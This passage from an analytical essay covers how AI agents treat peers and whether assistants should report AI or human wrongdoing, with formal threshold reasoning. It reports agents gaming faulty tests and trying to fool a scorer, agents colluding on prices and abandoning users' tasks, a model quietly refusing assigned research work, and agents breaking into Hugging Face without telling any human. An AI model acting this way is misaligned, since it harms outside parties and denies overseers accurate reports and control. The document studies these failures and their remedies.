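In the other run, the user asked Gemini to delete files to free up space. Gemini first copied the weights to another server, then deleted the originals and reported what it had done. Many careful administrators would also make a backup, because a deletion is permanent and the copy took less than an hour. Researchers can test whether a model is protecting a peer or just a valuable file by replacing the weights with something else. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* includes such a control, using a customer database that company policy describes as no longer needed. If a model rescues the database as often as the weights, we don't need loyalty to explain its behavior.

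The researchers also tried to make their scenarios less artificial in other ways, for example by naming real AI companies and replacing the games with a history of ordinary chats. They couldn't remove every sign of a test. In 16 runs with the commercial tools, agents inspected the weights file and saw that it was almost entirely zeros. In two of those runs, the agent also found the script that faked the file's size. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour after these discoveries.

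The behaviour could do harm even if the models were playing a role, because an assistant that plays the loyal colleague in a real firm still gives the manager a false mark. The objection matters more for predicting how assistants will behave elsewhere. If the trust scores prompted the role, an assistant without a file of such scores may mark honestly, and a firm would learn more by testing the assistant on the firm's own records.

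### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents can also go along with misconduct by imitating it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, meaning that the design and analysis of each were set down in writing before it was run. The experiments used 20,111 agents from six models, and about four in five of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

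Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a set of tests. One test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. Agents were forbidden to rig their code to pass the tests, and were told to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

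When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, where an automatic check had labelled each entry as accepted or rejected. The cheating rate was 4% when the record held only honest work and 94% when it held a cheat that the check had accepted.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no bad example to follow, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents that read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

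Nobody asked these agents to judge a teammate, so the results don't directly measure leniency. An agent could copy a cheat because it took the "accepted" label as permission, because it had learned a method that worked, or because it was following a teammate. Vaid's experiments help separate these explanations.

There is good evidence that permission helps explain the copying: agents copied the cheat because they saw that it had been accepted. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The agents also often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning.

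Permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents copied cheats that the system had rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 also cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test.

Who wrote a cheat seems to matter less than seeing one that works. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no named author, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Attributing the code to a teammate whose work the system had accepted made no further difference. In another experiment, all 84 agents copied a cheat described as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when the record described it as their own earlier attempt. A teammate's example may therefore have some extra influence, but agents also copied cheats that weren't attributed to a teammate.

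Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how much cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

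Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating. In one experiment, a single cheat with no warning led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one honest agent had posted a warning in the team's chat, 12 of 80 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 of 80 did. Warnings were less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about a cheat that had already been accepted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack on Hugging Face. This matters partly because, as these results suggest, a team in which nobody objects early could go wrong quickly.

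Claude Opus 5.5 behaved very differently from the other models, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So agents don't inevitably copy their teammates, although Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and only on programming problems.

Vaid points out that people also break rules more often after they see signs that others have, so the agents may have been behaving much as people do. But none of the teammates in these experiments was human, so we don't know whether the agents would copy a human's cheating as readily as another agent's.

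Agents copied 48 of 84 cheats that other agents had written, but only 11 of 84 that the experimenters had written. This difference may not be due to authorship, because the code itself also differed. The agents' cheats may have been easier to follow or closer to what the model would have written anyway. To test whether authorship matters, Vaid would have had to show the same code with a human's name on it in half the runs.

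### When agents obstruct each other

Several experiments by Anthropic suggest that AI agents don't get along when their tasks conflict. We would expect them to if they were loyal to each other as AIs.

In one experiment, three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The copies soon assumed that someone was getting in their way on purpose. They shut down each other's processes, locked each other out of accounts and disguised their own software as another agent's. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled, while 98% of runs with the more capable Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

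The truces weren't always good for the people the agents worked for. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up their own tasks. Each loser's user had asked for a particular language and hadn't agreed to a contest. A human contractor who dropped a client's job after losing a bet with another contractor would have to answer to the client. In the better truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a human to decide.

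In Anthropic's pricing experiments, agents that were supposed to compete began to cooperate almost at once. They had a private channel, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma game, agents running the same model all betrayed each other at the same time and did worse than if they had all cooperated.

The agents' goals and shared habits explain this behavior better than solidarity does. The sellers cooperated because higher prices served each seller's goal. The programmers fought because only one language could win. The players in the prisoner's dilemma made the same choice, which was bad for all of them, because they ran on the same model.

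Two incidents in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also don't fit the idea that AI agents are simply loyal to each other. In one, described in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company ran a controlled experiment that asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that would make models misaligned. Claude became uncomfortable with the task and was willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones. Anthropic discovered the refusals only three days later, when somebody reviewed the notebook by hand.

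In this case, Claude may have been protecting other models from harmful training, or it may have been protecting people, since the same methods could help someone build a dangerous system. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic's process was at fault, perhaps along with a lack of trust, and argues that Claude needs to be free to refuse openly. When agents share notes, one agent's discomfort could also spread to the others, as the cheats did in Vaid's networks. The whole group might then refuse a task even if none of them cared what happened to another model.

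For a comparison with humans, Anthropic could also ask Claude to invent new ways of turning honest trainees into dishonest employees. If Claude refuses just as often, it probably objects to corrupting others in general.

In the other incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task that included starting new agents on a group of computers with very sensitive resources, and nobody was monitoring them. The agent deleted a number of other jobs on the shared system, which led people to notice it and shut it down. The deletion was apparently an accident, so it doesn't show hostility to other agents. But an agent that took special care of its peers would presumably have checked whose jobs they were.

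Neither the fight over the program nor these incidents had a matched version with a human, so we can't tell whether the agents would have been gentler with a human engineer or just as rough. In one run, Mythos Preview considered cutting off two other accounts and described this as "potentially harmful to real colleagues", which suggests it may not have known whether humans were using those accounts.

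### An experiment that could show a double standard

A firm could test its assistant by having it mark the same 20 pieces of work many times. The record would list the bookkeeping agent as the author in half the runs and the clerk in the other half. The assistant's history with each would be identical, down to the wording of past messages.

The firm would also need runs in which the mark has no consequences. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether the assistant was protecting the agent or just liked its work more. The results for 100 runs of each version might look like this:

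| Author of the work | Inflated marks when nothing depends on them | Inflated marks when failing ends the job | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Human clerk | 5 | 55 | 50 |

The threat to the job raised the number of inflated marks by 50 for both the agent and the clerk, so the assistant is equally protective of both when their jobs are at risk. It is also more generous to agents all the time, which is a double standard in marking. The firm would need different remedies for these two problems. If it looked only at the runs with consequences, it would see 70 inflated marks for the agent and 55 for the clerk, and might mistakenly conclude that the assistant protects agents more.

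The consequences for the agent and the clerk also have to match. Shutting down an agent and firing a clerk may not be equally bad, and an assistant could reasonably take that into account in some decisions. The firm could start with a consequence that means much the same for both, such as moving the colleague to simpler work, and then test dismissal and shutdown. If the assistant treats the two differently only when the consequences are harsher, the difference probably comes from its estimate of what each would lose.

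Varying the kind of agent would also help, because the assistant might protect copies of itself but not agents that run on another company's model. That would be favouritism towards its own model rather than towards AI in general. The firm should confirm, as the replicators did, that the assistant noticed who had done the work.

The firm would need about 400 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of ten percentage points when the rates are around 50%. That many runs would be impractical with human markers but is cheap with an AI assistant.

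Researchers could study copying the same way, by repeating Vaid's experiments with identical code and labels but telling half the agents that their teammates are human programmers. They could do the same with the warnings, to see whether agents listen more to a human who objects than to another agent who does.

A firm can protect itself before the results are in. It can keep the shutdown policy out of the documents the assistant reads while marking, keep the record of past cooperation out of its memory for that task, and have a person decide what happens to agents that fail. These precautions would also help with the clerk's marks, and they would work whether the assistant is loyal to agents, to colleagues in general or only to the role it thinks it is playing.

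## Should an assistant report an AI agent as it would report a human?

Suppose the assistant has refused to use the altered dates and plans to check next week's invoices line by line. It still has to decide whether to tell anyone what it found.

Telling the finance manager would be an internal report. The manager can look at the invoices the same afternoon, and if the assistant has misread a delivery note, the mistake goes no further. Telling the bank or a regulator without the firm's permission would be whistleblowing, which breaches the firm's confidentiality and can't be undone.

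In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) start from Peter Jubb's definition of a whistleblower: a person with privileged access to an organisation's information who chooses to disclose serious wrongdoing under the organisation's control to an outside body that could put it right. The definition applies whether a human or an AI agent did the wrong, since a firm controls its software as well as its staff. But it requires the whistleblower to be a person, which Slavkovik and colleagues suggest may need amending.

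### OpenAI's ban on enforcing morality

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) forbids a model from whistleblowing on its own initiative. It lists goals that a model may not adopt for itself, including earning revenue for OpenAI, avoiding shutdown and "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and gives whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples of enforcement. The rule is at the root level, so users and developers can't override it. A user can presumably still get help with a letter to a regulator, because the model would then be following an instruction and not a goal of its own.

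The reason appears in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that models should pursue on their own initiative. OpenAI does report some users to the police itself. Automated monitoring looks for users who break its policies, and a human then reviews the case and decides whether to refer it. The company may do so if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to the public.

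Telling the finance manager about the bookkeeping agent is part of the assistant's job, though a broad reading of the ban might forbid it, since reporting a colleague is one way to enforce a rule. The Spec lets a model take law and morality into account where this is "strictly instrumental" to following its instructions. The manager asked for an accurate reconciliation and can't have one while some of the dates are false.

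Other parts of the Spec support this reading. In one example, a user asks the model to follow the security instructions on a company web page, which include switching off two-factor login and giving outsiders administrator access. The model should tell the user that somebody may have tampered with the page, and wait for an answer. If the model should warn the user about a suspicious web page, it should presumably warn them about a suspicious agent too.

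The ban seems to rule out searching for wrongdoing. If the assistant read six months of the agent's messages to see what else the agent had done, it would be pursuing a goal nobody had given it. The assistant also shouldn't intervene without permission. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user is having trouble with a peer, and the model may suggest ways to approach the peer but must never message the peer on its own. By the same reasoning, the assistant can tell the manager that a supplier's agent lied about a delivery, but it shouldn't complain to the supplier unless the manager wants it to.

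The right response is less clear when the assistant's own user is behind the misconduct. Suppose a sales director told the bookkeeping agent to move the dates, and the same director now asks the assistant for the reconciliation. Telling the director would achieve nothing. Telling the finance manager would keep the matter inside the firm, but it would mean going over the user's head, which many people would call whistleblowing. The firm can avoid this problem by naming an overseer in the assistant's developer instructions, which outrank the user's. Without such an instruction, the Spec gives the assistant a clear basis for refusing, but not for contacting someone else.

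The ban covers reports about human and AI wrongdoers alike. Under it, an assistant may not write to a regulator about a clerk or an AI agent, but it may tell its user about either.

### An official route for machines

Slavkovik and colleagues disagree with OpenAI about whistleblowing, though less than their title suggests. They argue that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle, partly because companies know far more about their products than users do. One of their examples is software that asks website visitors for permission to collect their data. Researchers have found that some sites collect the data even when the visitor says no. The consent software could detect this and report it to the company. If nothing changed, it could report it to an auditor, and eventually to the user and the regulator.

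They reject what they call "random snitching", in which a model emails whichever authority or newspaper it thinks of. They propose that an institution first set up authorised reporting channels, ordered from the company's compliance staff to an independent auditor to a regulator. An agent has to start with the compliance staff unless the case is urgent, and the report moves up if the staff fail to act within set limits.

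A report counts as protected whistleblowing only if the agent had legitimate access to the information, the allegation is serious, and the claim is coherent and does not contradict reliable evidence such as logs. The institution then replaces the agent's name with a pseudonym, limits who can see the material and opens an investigation. If an agent discloses secrets in a way that does not meet these conditions, the institution penalises it for breaching confidentiality.

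The first step in the escalation process is an internal report, which OpenAI's rules also appear to allow when it serves the principal's instructions. The main disagreement is about reporting to an auditor or a regulator. Slavkovik and colleagues think agents in some roles have a duty to do so when the company that made or deployed them has done something seriously wrong. OpenAI could reply that hardly any firm has set up such a process, so a model that acts on this duty today would have to improvise. Slavkovik and colleagues accept that the law and the engineering both need much more work, and describe their current proposal as closer to auditing than to whistleblowing.

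The law protects human reporters better than it protects people who use machines to report. A 2019 European Union directive requires organisations to provide reporting channels and protects people who use them from retaliation. Slavkovik and colleagues ask whether this protection extends to an engineer who builds a system that reports automatically, and who is liable if the system makes a false accusation. The engineer needs protection because, unlike an AI agent, they can lose their salary.

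Their mechanism covers only reports about the company that makes or deploys the agent. They treat disclosures about users as exceptions to confidentiality, like those a doctor may sometimes make, and favour very strong privacy at home. In one of their cases, a smart house detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room and calls the police. A teenager can reasonably expect privacy from the household's devices, but an AI agent such as a cleaning robot has no obvious claim to keep from its owner that it repeatedly breaks into a locked cupboard.

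Reporting on other agents has been called perhaps the hardest case to argue for, because it isn't clear how much one agent learns about another's behaviour. That seems a weak objection where agents share a workspace. An assistant that shares a log with a bookkeeping agent, for example, can already see who changed the invoices. A better reason to leave other agents out of a whistleblowing scheme is that an internal report is usually enough, since the bookkeeping agent has an operator who can stop it. If the operator refuses because it profits from the false accounts, then the operator is the wrongdoer, and the scheme already covers that case.

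Some proposals go further and would reward agents for reporting collusion. Competition authorities similarly reduce or cancel the fine for the first company in a price-fixing cartel to confess. The same approach might have broken up the agreement on minimum prices that Anthropic's competing sales agents reached within three rounds.

Rewarding reports can encourage false accusations if the penalty for a false report is too small. If an agent gains 10 points for a correct report and loses 10 for a false one, it gains on average only when it is more than 50% sure. If the penalty is 1 point, it gains whenever it is more than 9% sure, and with no penalty it does best by accusing everyone. Agents could also collude just to take turns reporting each other, if the reward for reporting is larger than the punishment for colluding. A reward also turns reporting into a goal in itself, which is what OpenAI's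 rule is meant to prevent. These proposals would work better where a human or a reliable record can confirm each report before anyone hands out points.

### How often models report people

Researchers have tested whether models report human wrongdoing without being told to. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss WhistleBench, a set of tests from *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) by Agrawal and others. The tests give a model evidence of misconduct while it does another task. An attempt to whistleblow means that, without the user's approval, the model emails an official, a journalist or an internal authority, or saves incriminating messages somewhere it shouldn't.

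Agrawal and others found that the rate at which models reported people varied widely between model families. It rose when the instructions encouraged the model to act morally, and it fell when the model had a more complex task.

The definition also combines reporting inside a company with reporting outside it. If one model emails the compliance department in 30 of 100 cases and another emails a newspaper in 30 of 100, both score 30%, though most firms would want the first model and not the second. Slavkovik and colleagues similarly argue that treating any disclosure outside the conversation as whistleblowing oversimplifies it.

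To test whether an assistant reports humans and AI agents alike, a developer would have to run each case twice, changing only whether the culprit is a human or an AI agent, and count internal and outside reports separately. The attack on Hugging Face shows what many agents did when they saw other agents misbehave, although it wasn't an experiment of this kind.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so it could measure the models' capabilities. It had meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet.

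Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

On the evening of 8 July, a stuck agent left a request for help in shared software where other agents could see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through this unsanctioned message board. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release,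 and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to the others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest.

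On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details on the public internet and shared them. The next day, the agents got into Hugging Face's systems to look for information about the scorer. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them joined in, and about 700 agents took part overall. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Many agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

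The agents gained nothing from this. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they got their flags, so they could have passed days earlier with the ones they already had.

Many of the agents knew they were doing something nobody had authorised. One reasoned that attacking outside systems was beyond the task's intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it had permission to attack only its target, but when a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it resumed as if someone with authority had approved.

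OpenAI says a few agents read the board, called the attack unethical and refused to take part. It also says that some took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

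METR had a model search about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning for cases where an agent had considered telling a human. It found ten possible cases, but some were false alarms. Between three and six agents, or fewer than one in 200, had considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the break-in the next day. If an agent had alerted OpenAI when the attack began, the company would have had about eight days' warning. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

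### Loyalty, task focus or no way to report

The agents may have kept quiet out of loyalty to each other. METR had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 21 of them mentioned helping peers or the group. Some agents gave up their own chance of success for the others, and one used the word "altruistic" to describe a plan that could only benefit its peers.

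But loyalty doesn't explain the silence very well. An agent that wanted to protect its peers would have thought about telling a human and decided against it for their sake. Hardly any agents thought about telling a human, and none of the reasons METR lists for those that did was about protecting anyone. The motives of the 100 agents also suggest something other than loyalty, since 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, but the gap between 97 and 21 is large enough to remain even if many of them are wrong.

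Task focus is a better explanation. One agent found exposed login details, considered reporting them, and decided that this wasn't its task. The instructions told agents to get a flag and didn't mention watching for misconduct by other agents. Consistent with this, WhistleBench found that models report less when their work is more complex. Still, the agents seeking the flag didn't focus only on their own tasks, since many spent hours on other agents' problems. They seem to have adopted the group's goal of beating the scorer and ignored whatever didn't serve it.

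Some agents also saw no way to report. One noticed what it called a massive security breach, asked itself whether it could notify someone, and answered, "No user." Another decided to stop using data it shouldn't have had, but thought it couldn't report the problem to anyone outside.

This explanation is only partly convincing, since the agents had internet access and had found a way to send email. They had spent days getting around obstacles, yet METR saw no sign that they looked for a way to reach a human. But the email account belonged to somebody else, so using it to report the break-in would have been another misuse of stolen access. An agent could have described the message board in its final answer, but it expected an automated scorer to read that, not a person.

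Some agents did raise problems, but with other members of the group that was causing them. After one agent saw a private key in a log, it posted a call for urgent containment on the message board. METR notes that agents sometimes treated the board as a reasonable authority.

Training may have contributed too. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in some settings. A model trained never to whistleblow may also learn to avoid reporting in general, including to its own developer. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so this is speculation, but OpenAI could test it.

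None of these explanations shows that the agents had a lower standard for AI than for humans. The board had no human attackers for comparison. Most of the agents were also taking part in the misconduct, and people who take part in a fraud rarely report it either. Researchers could test each explanation by repeating a harmless version of the situation and changing one thing at a time. If agents report more once they have a button that reaches a human, the lack of a channel was part of the problem. If they report more when their instructions say that reporting is part of the job, task focus was also part of the problem. If they report human contractors but not agents for posting the same messages, that would be evidence of loyalty to AI.

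METR's evidence is limited because METR itself relied on AI agents to report on AI agents. The records were far too long for people to read in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although some of the attackers had run on the same model. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacker had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying the act was, because the attacker had approval from the board.

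METR saw no sign that the analysis agents lied, though it couldn't rule it out. It also didn't test whether they would have been as charitable to a human hacker. A firm that uses one agent to report on others should read some of the original records as well as the summaries.

### Reports that nobody acts on

Even if an agent had reported the message board, OpenAI might not have stopped the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert from a security tool traced the activity to agents using shared software as a message board. They advised that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the software, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted its tests on 7 July. The leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the board or understand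 its significance.

People at OpenAI had also seen the warning signs, but the information didn't reach anyone who would act on it. The same could have happened to an agent's report. A reporting channel is therefore of little use if it only lets agents reach humans who can't stop what is being reported.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also monitors models' written reasoning more widely, and says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It is training models to report broken tasks, stop safely and distrust instructions from agents without authority.

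Monitoring of this kind reduces but doesn't eliminate the need for agents to report each other. A monitor covers only what OpenAI has connected it to, and it wasn't running on these tests. An agent doing the work may notice something nobody thought to monitor.

### How sure the assistant should be

If an assistant reports only when it is certain, it will miss most misconduct, and if it reports every suspicion, it will accuse many innocent colleagues. Let *B* be the benefit of a correct report, *C* the cost of a false one, and *p* the probability that the colleague is guilty. A report then brings an average benefit of *p* × *B* and an average cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. The benefit is greater when:

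*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose a correct report gains 100 points, whether it is about a human or an AI agent. A false report loses 50 points if it is about a human, who may suffer through an investigation, and 5 if it is about an agent, which somebody has to pause and check. The assistant should then report a human when it is more than 33% sure of wrongdoing and an agent when it is more than 4.8% sure.

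Suppose that one task in 10,000 involves misconduct, and that the assistant runs an automated check that catches 90% of misconduct and falsely flags 0.1% of honest tasks. Among a million tasks, the check would flag 90 of the 100 that involve misconduct and about 1,000 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only about 8% of the flags (90 of 1,090) would be right, even though the check sounds accurate.

Eight percent is above the threshold for reporting the agent and below the threshold for reporting the human, so an assistant that applies the same rule to both should report the agent and not the human on identical evidence. If agents did all million tasks, reporting every flag would bring 9,000 points of benefit and 5,000 points of harm. If humans did them, the benefit would be the same, but the harm would be 50,000 points.

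Supporters of both views can cite this result. Those who favor the same standard can say that the rule never mentions AI, and that a human who would lose as little as an agent from a false report should be treated the same way. Those who favor different standards can say that almost no such humans exist, so in practice the assistant needs one threshold for people and another for agents. Some would add that a person has a right not to be accused on weak evidence, even if the accusation would help others, and that a number for *C* doesn't capture what humans are owed.

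The values of *B* and *C* are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. With the same check, reporting the agent stops being worthwhile once a false report does more than 9 points of harm. A false report that also exposes a person could easily do that much. For example, a sole trader whose agent is falsely reported may lose a week's business.

The benefit can also shrink if false reports make the manager less attentive. At a threshold of 4.8%, about eleven of every twelve reports from this check would be false, and a manager who gets that many may stop reading them carefully. If the manager acts on only one correct report in ten, the average benefit of a correct report falls from 100 to 10, and the threshold for reporting the agent rises to 33%, the same as for the human.

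The assistant can usually look further before it decides, which helps. If it runs a second, equally accurate check on the flagged tasks, and the two checks' errors are independent, about 81 guilty cases and one innocent one will remain flagged. The assistant could then report humans and agents alike. But if the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, as it might if both use the same model, about 500 innocent cases will remain flagged and only 14% of the remaining flags will be correct.

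The same formula shows why whistleblowing needs much stronger evidence than an internal report. An unfounded letter to a regulator could damage a firm, its staff and its customers before anyone inside the firm could correct it. If such a letter counts as a loss of 2,000 points, the assistant would have to be more than 95% sure its accusation was right, whether it was accusing a clerk or an AI agent.

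If a widely used model handled 100 million tasks a day and reported every flag from the check above, regulators would receive about 9,000 correct reports and 100,000 false ones daily. A human whistleblower may also be wrong, but usually makes only one report, after months of worry. The volume of false reports seems a better argument for OpenAI's ban than any doubt about whether models can recognise wrongdoing, and it applies equally to reports about humans and about AI agents.

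### Reporting the altered accounts

In the case of the altered accounts, the assistant may begin with only a flag from an automated check. At 8%, it shouldn't accuse the clerk. It might have enough evidence to report the agent, but it can read the delivery notes in a few seconds, so it should do that first in both cases.

If the notes show that the firm delivered the goods in April, the new dates are almost certainly wrong, but the assistant still doesn't know whether the colleague falsified them or made a mistake. Say it thinks falsification is 20% likely. By the figures above, it should then accuse an AI agent of falsification but not a human clerk.

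However, a useful report on the agent has to include who set the sales target and who let the agent edit invoices. If the finance manager reads the report as an accusation against the sales director, a false report might do 30 points of harm instead of 5. That raises the threshold to 23%, and the assistant should no longer accuse the agent either. Within a firm, a report on an agent will often implicate a person, so the gap between the two thresholds may be much smaller than it would be with harms of 5 and 50 points.

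The assistant can avoid most of this difficulty by reporting what it knows without accusing anyone. It can tell the manager that the ledger has March dates for several sales the firm delivered in April, say which account made the edits and when, and add that it doesn't know why. If there turns out to be a good explanation, the report will have done little harm to anyone, whether a clerk or an agent made the edits, so the assistant should send it in either case.

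The assistant should send the report quickly, because the bank may be about to rely on the figures. If it later finds that it was wrong, it should correct the report just as quickly, especially if the report named a person.

The manager may read the report and do nothing. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant can then raise the matter again and refuse to prepare false figures for the bank, but it can't contact the bank on its own initiative. Under the scheme that Slavkovik and colleagues propose, the report would go next to an independent auditor, if the firm had set up that channel and the case concerned the firm's own conduct. By then the case would concern the firm's conduct, because a manager who knowingly sends false dates to the bank is deceiving it, whether a clerk or an agent typed them.
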